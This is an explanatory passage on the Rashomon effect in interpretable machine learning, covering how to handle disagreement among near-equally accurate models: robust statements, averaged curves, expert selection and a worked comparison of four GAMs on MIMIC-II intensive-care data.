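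A user who wants definite statements can keep only those that hold in every model of nearly equal accuracy. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) applies this approach to feature attributions. If one loan model ranks age first, income second and debt third, and another swaps income and debt, the user can say that age comes first but not which of the other two comes next. Widening the accuracy tolerance can only remove statements, so those that survive a wide tolerance don't depend on fine differences in accuracy. However, a single odd model can remove a true statement, and a mistake that all the models share will remain.

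The same comparison works for curves. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) combines the partial dependence curves of near-equal models into one curve with a band around it. On most of 35 regression datasets, the band covered less than 70 percent of the best model's curve, so the best model alone would often have given an atypical account. But if the band is a confidence interval for the average curve, it narrows as the user adds models and may then exclude many of the individual curves. Plotting all the curves avoids this problem.

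### Averaging the models or asking an expert

If several models pass these checks, the user can average them. Fisher and colleagues warn that this may not solve the problem, because many different averages may also fit equally well. Ley and colleagues found that plain averaging needs a large number of neural networks before the explanations agree. They tested two other methods: averaging copies of a trained network with small random changes to the weights, and averaging networks that lie on a path of nearly constant loss between two trained ones. Combining both methods gave up to a fivefold improvement over plain averaging with the same number of trained networks.

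Averaging models is safer than averaging their explanations. Bensmail's averaged gene lists often matched no model whose accuracy anyone had tested. With GAMs, a user can average the curves on the log-odds scale and get another GAM, which the user can then score. Its log loss can't be worse than the average log loss of its members. But if two of four curves drop by 0.8 in log odds and the other two don't drop, the averaged curve drops by 0.4, which is wrong if the true drop is either 0.8 or zero.

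The alternative is to let a subject expert choose. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the papers on model class reliance and the importance distribution, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) that having many good models makes this easier. Noise in the outcomes makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so users turn to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models score about equally well. If this set of good models is large, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, some of the good models are likely to be simple. Users can then get a model that an expert can read without giving up accuracy.

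Rudin's experience supports this. In a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the regressions helped correct the data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had described a similar experience to Breiman in 2001. Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin considers it normal for noisy problems.

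Rudin acknowledges that the argument has conditions. It doesn't apply to tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the label involves almost no chance and large neural networks clearly perform best. Noise also doesn't guarantee that a particular class of simple models will be good enough. Deaths in intensive care, for example, are hard to predict, yet the random forest did better than any GAM on MIMIC-II.

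Even where a simple and accurate model exists, it may not be true. In the example with correlated inputs, the model that uses only $x_1$ is simpler than the true formula and almost as accurate, but it leaves out half of the real effects. Rudin doesn't claim that simple, accurate models are true, and recommends other methods, such as the importance distribution or comparisons between closely matched cases, for studying how the data arose.

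Experts may also choose the account they already believe. A doctor who knows that treatment changes at a blood pressure of 175 will find a dip in the model's curve there convincing, even though tree models can produce the same dip when the true relationship is smooth. If experts accept 90 percent of true curves and 70 percent of false ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a curve is right by only 1.3.

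The user can measure how well experts judge models by showing them curves fitted to semi-synthetic data, where the right answer is known, without naming the algorithms. It would also help to have the experts write down the shape they expect before they see any curves. If they then choose a model that contradicts their expectation, the choice is less likely to reflect what they already believed. Experts are probably most useful when they know something the data doesn't record, like the doctors who recognised why pneumonia patients with asthma had survived.

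### A choice among four intensive-care models

These checks could be used together on the MIMIC-II records, for example, although nobody has run all of them on that file. Four of the GAMs in the 2021 study had nearly the same AUC, and the table also gives their worst-case recovery scores on the semi-synthetic versions of the file.

| Model | AUC | Worst-case recovery | Dips in the blood-pressure curve |
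|---|---|---|---|
| XGB | 0.835 | 73.9 | yes |
| EBM | 0.834 | 61.2 | yes |
| FLAM | 0.834 | 62.9 | no |
| Spline | 0.828 | 72.7 | no |

Differences in AUC this small don't rule out any of the models. A paired comparison of log loss on the same patients might, and is worth running before treating Spline as equally good. The random forest's AUC of 0.860 is a bigger concern because it suggests that all four models may miss interactions between inputs. A user who mainly needs good predictions should consider the forest, or a GAM with added terms for pairs of inputs.

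Someone who wants readable curves can skip most of the checks on the explanation tool. Refitting the models on resampled data would probably reproduce their disagreement. The drop in risk at an oxygen reading of 332 comes from a large group of patients, so EBM and FLAM should show it in nearly every resample, and Spline should smooth it out every time. The blood-pressure dips are less certain, and the user could dismiss them if they appeared in some refits but not others.

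EBM and XGB both learned false jumps from semi-synthetic data, so those dips may also be false, even though the two models agree about them. Agreement between EBM and FLAM about the drop at 332 is stronger evidence, because the two algorithms work differently.

Because the user already knows that the drop comes from filled-in readings, they should add a yes-or-no input for whether a measurement exists and refit all four models. This might remove the distortion in Spline's curve, and with it one of the main reasons for rejecting Spline. Correcting the data is the best response to the disagreement, since choosing any of the four original models would leave the problem in the data.

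No such fact settles the blood-pressure question. The user could compare death rates just below and just above 175. If the rates were 12 and 9 percent, it would take about 830 patients on each side for the gap to equal two standard errors, and the file may not have that many so close to the threshold. Other differences between the patients could also explain the gap. Treatment records would be better evidence, because they would show whether doctors do more for patients above 175.

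XGB is a reasonable default, with the highest AUC and the best recovery score. But it leads Spline in recovery by only 1.2 points, and the scores depend on which patterns the researchers planted. The choice may depend on which mistake would do more harm. A smoother blood-pressure curve is safer if the hospital might copy a false threshold into its treatment rules. For finding faults in the records, a tree-based model is better, because a smooth curve could have hidden the drop at 332.
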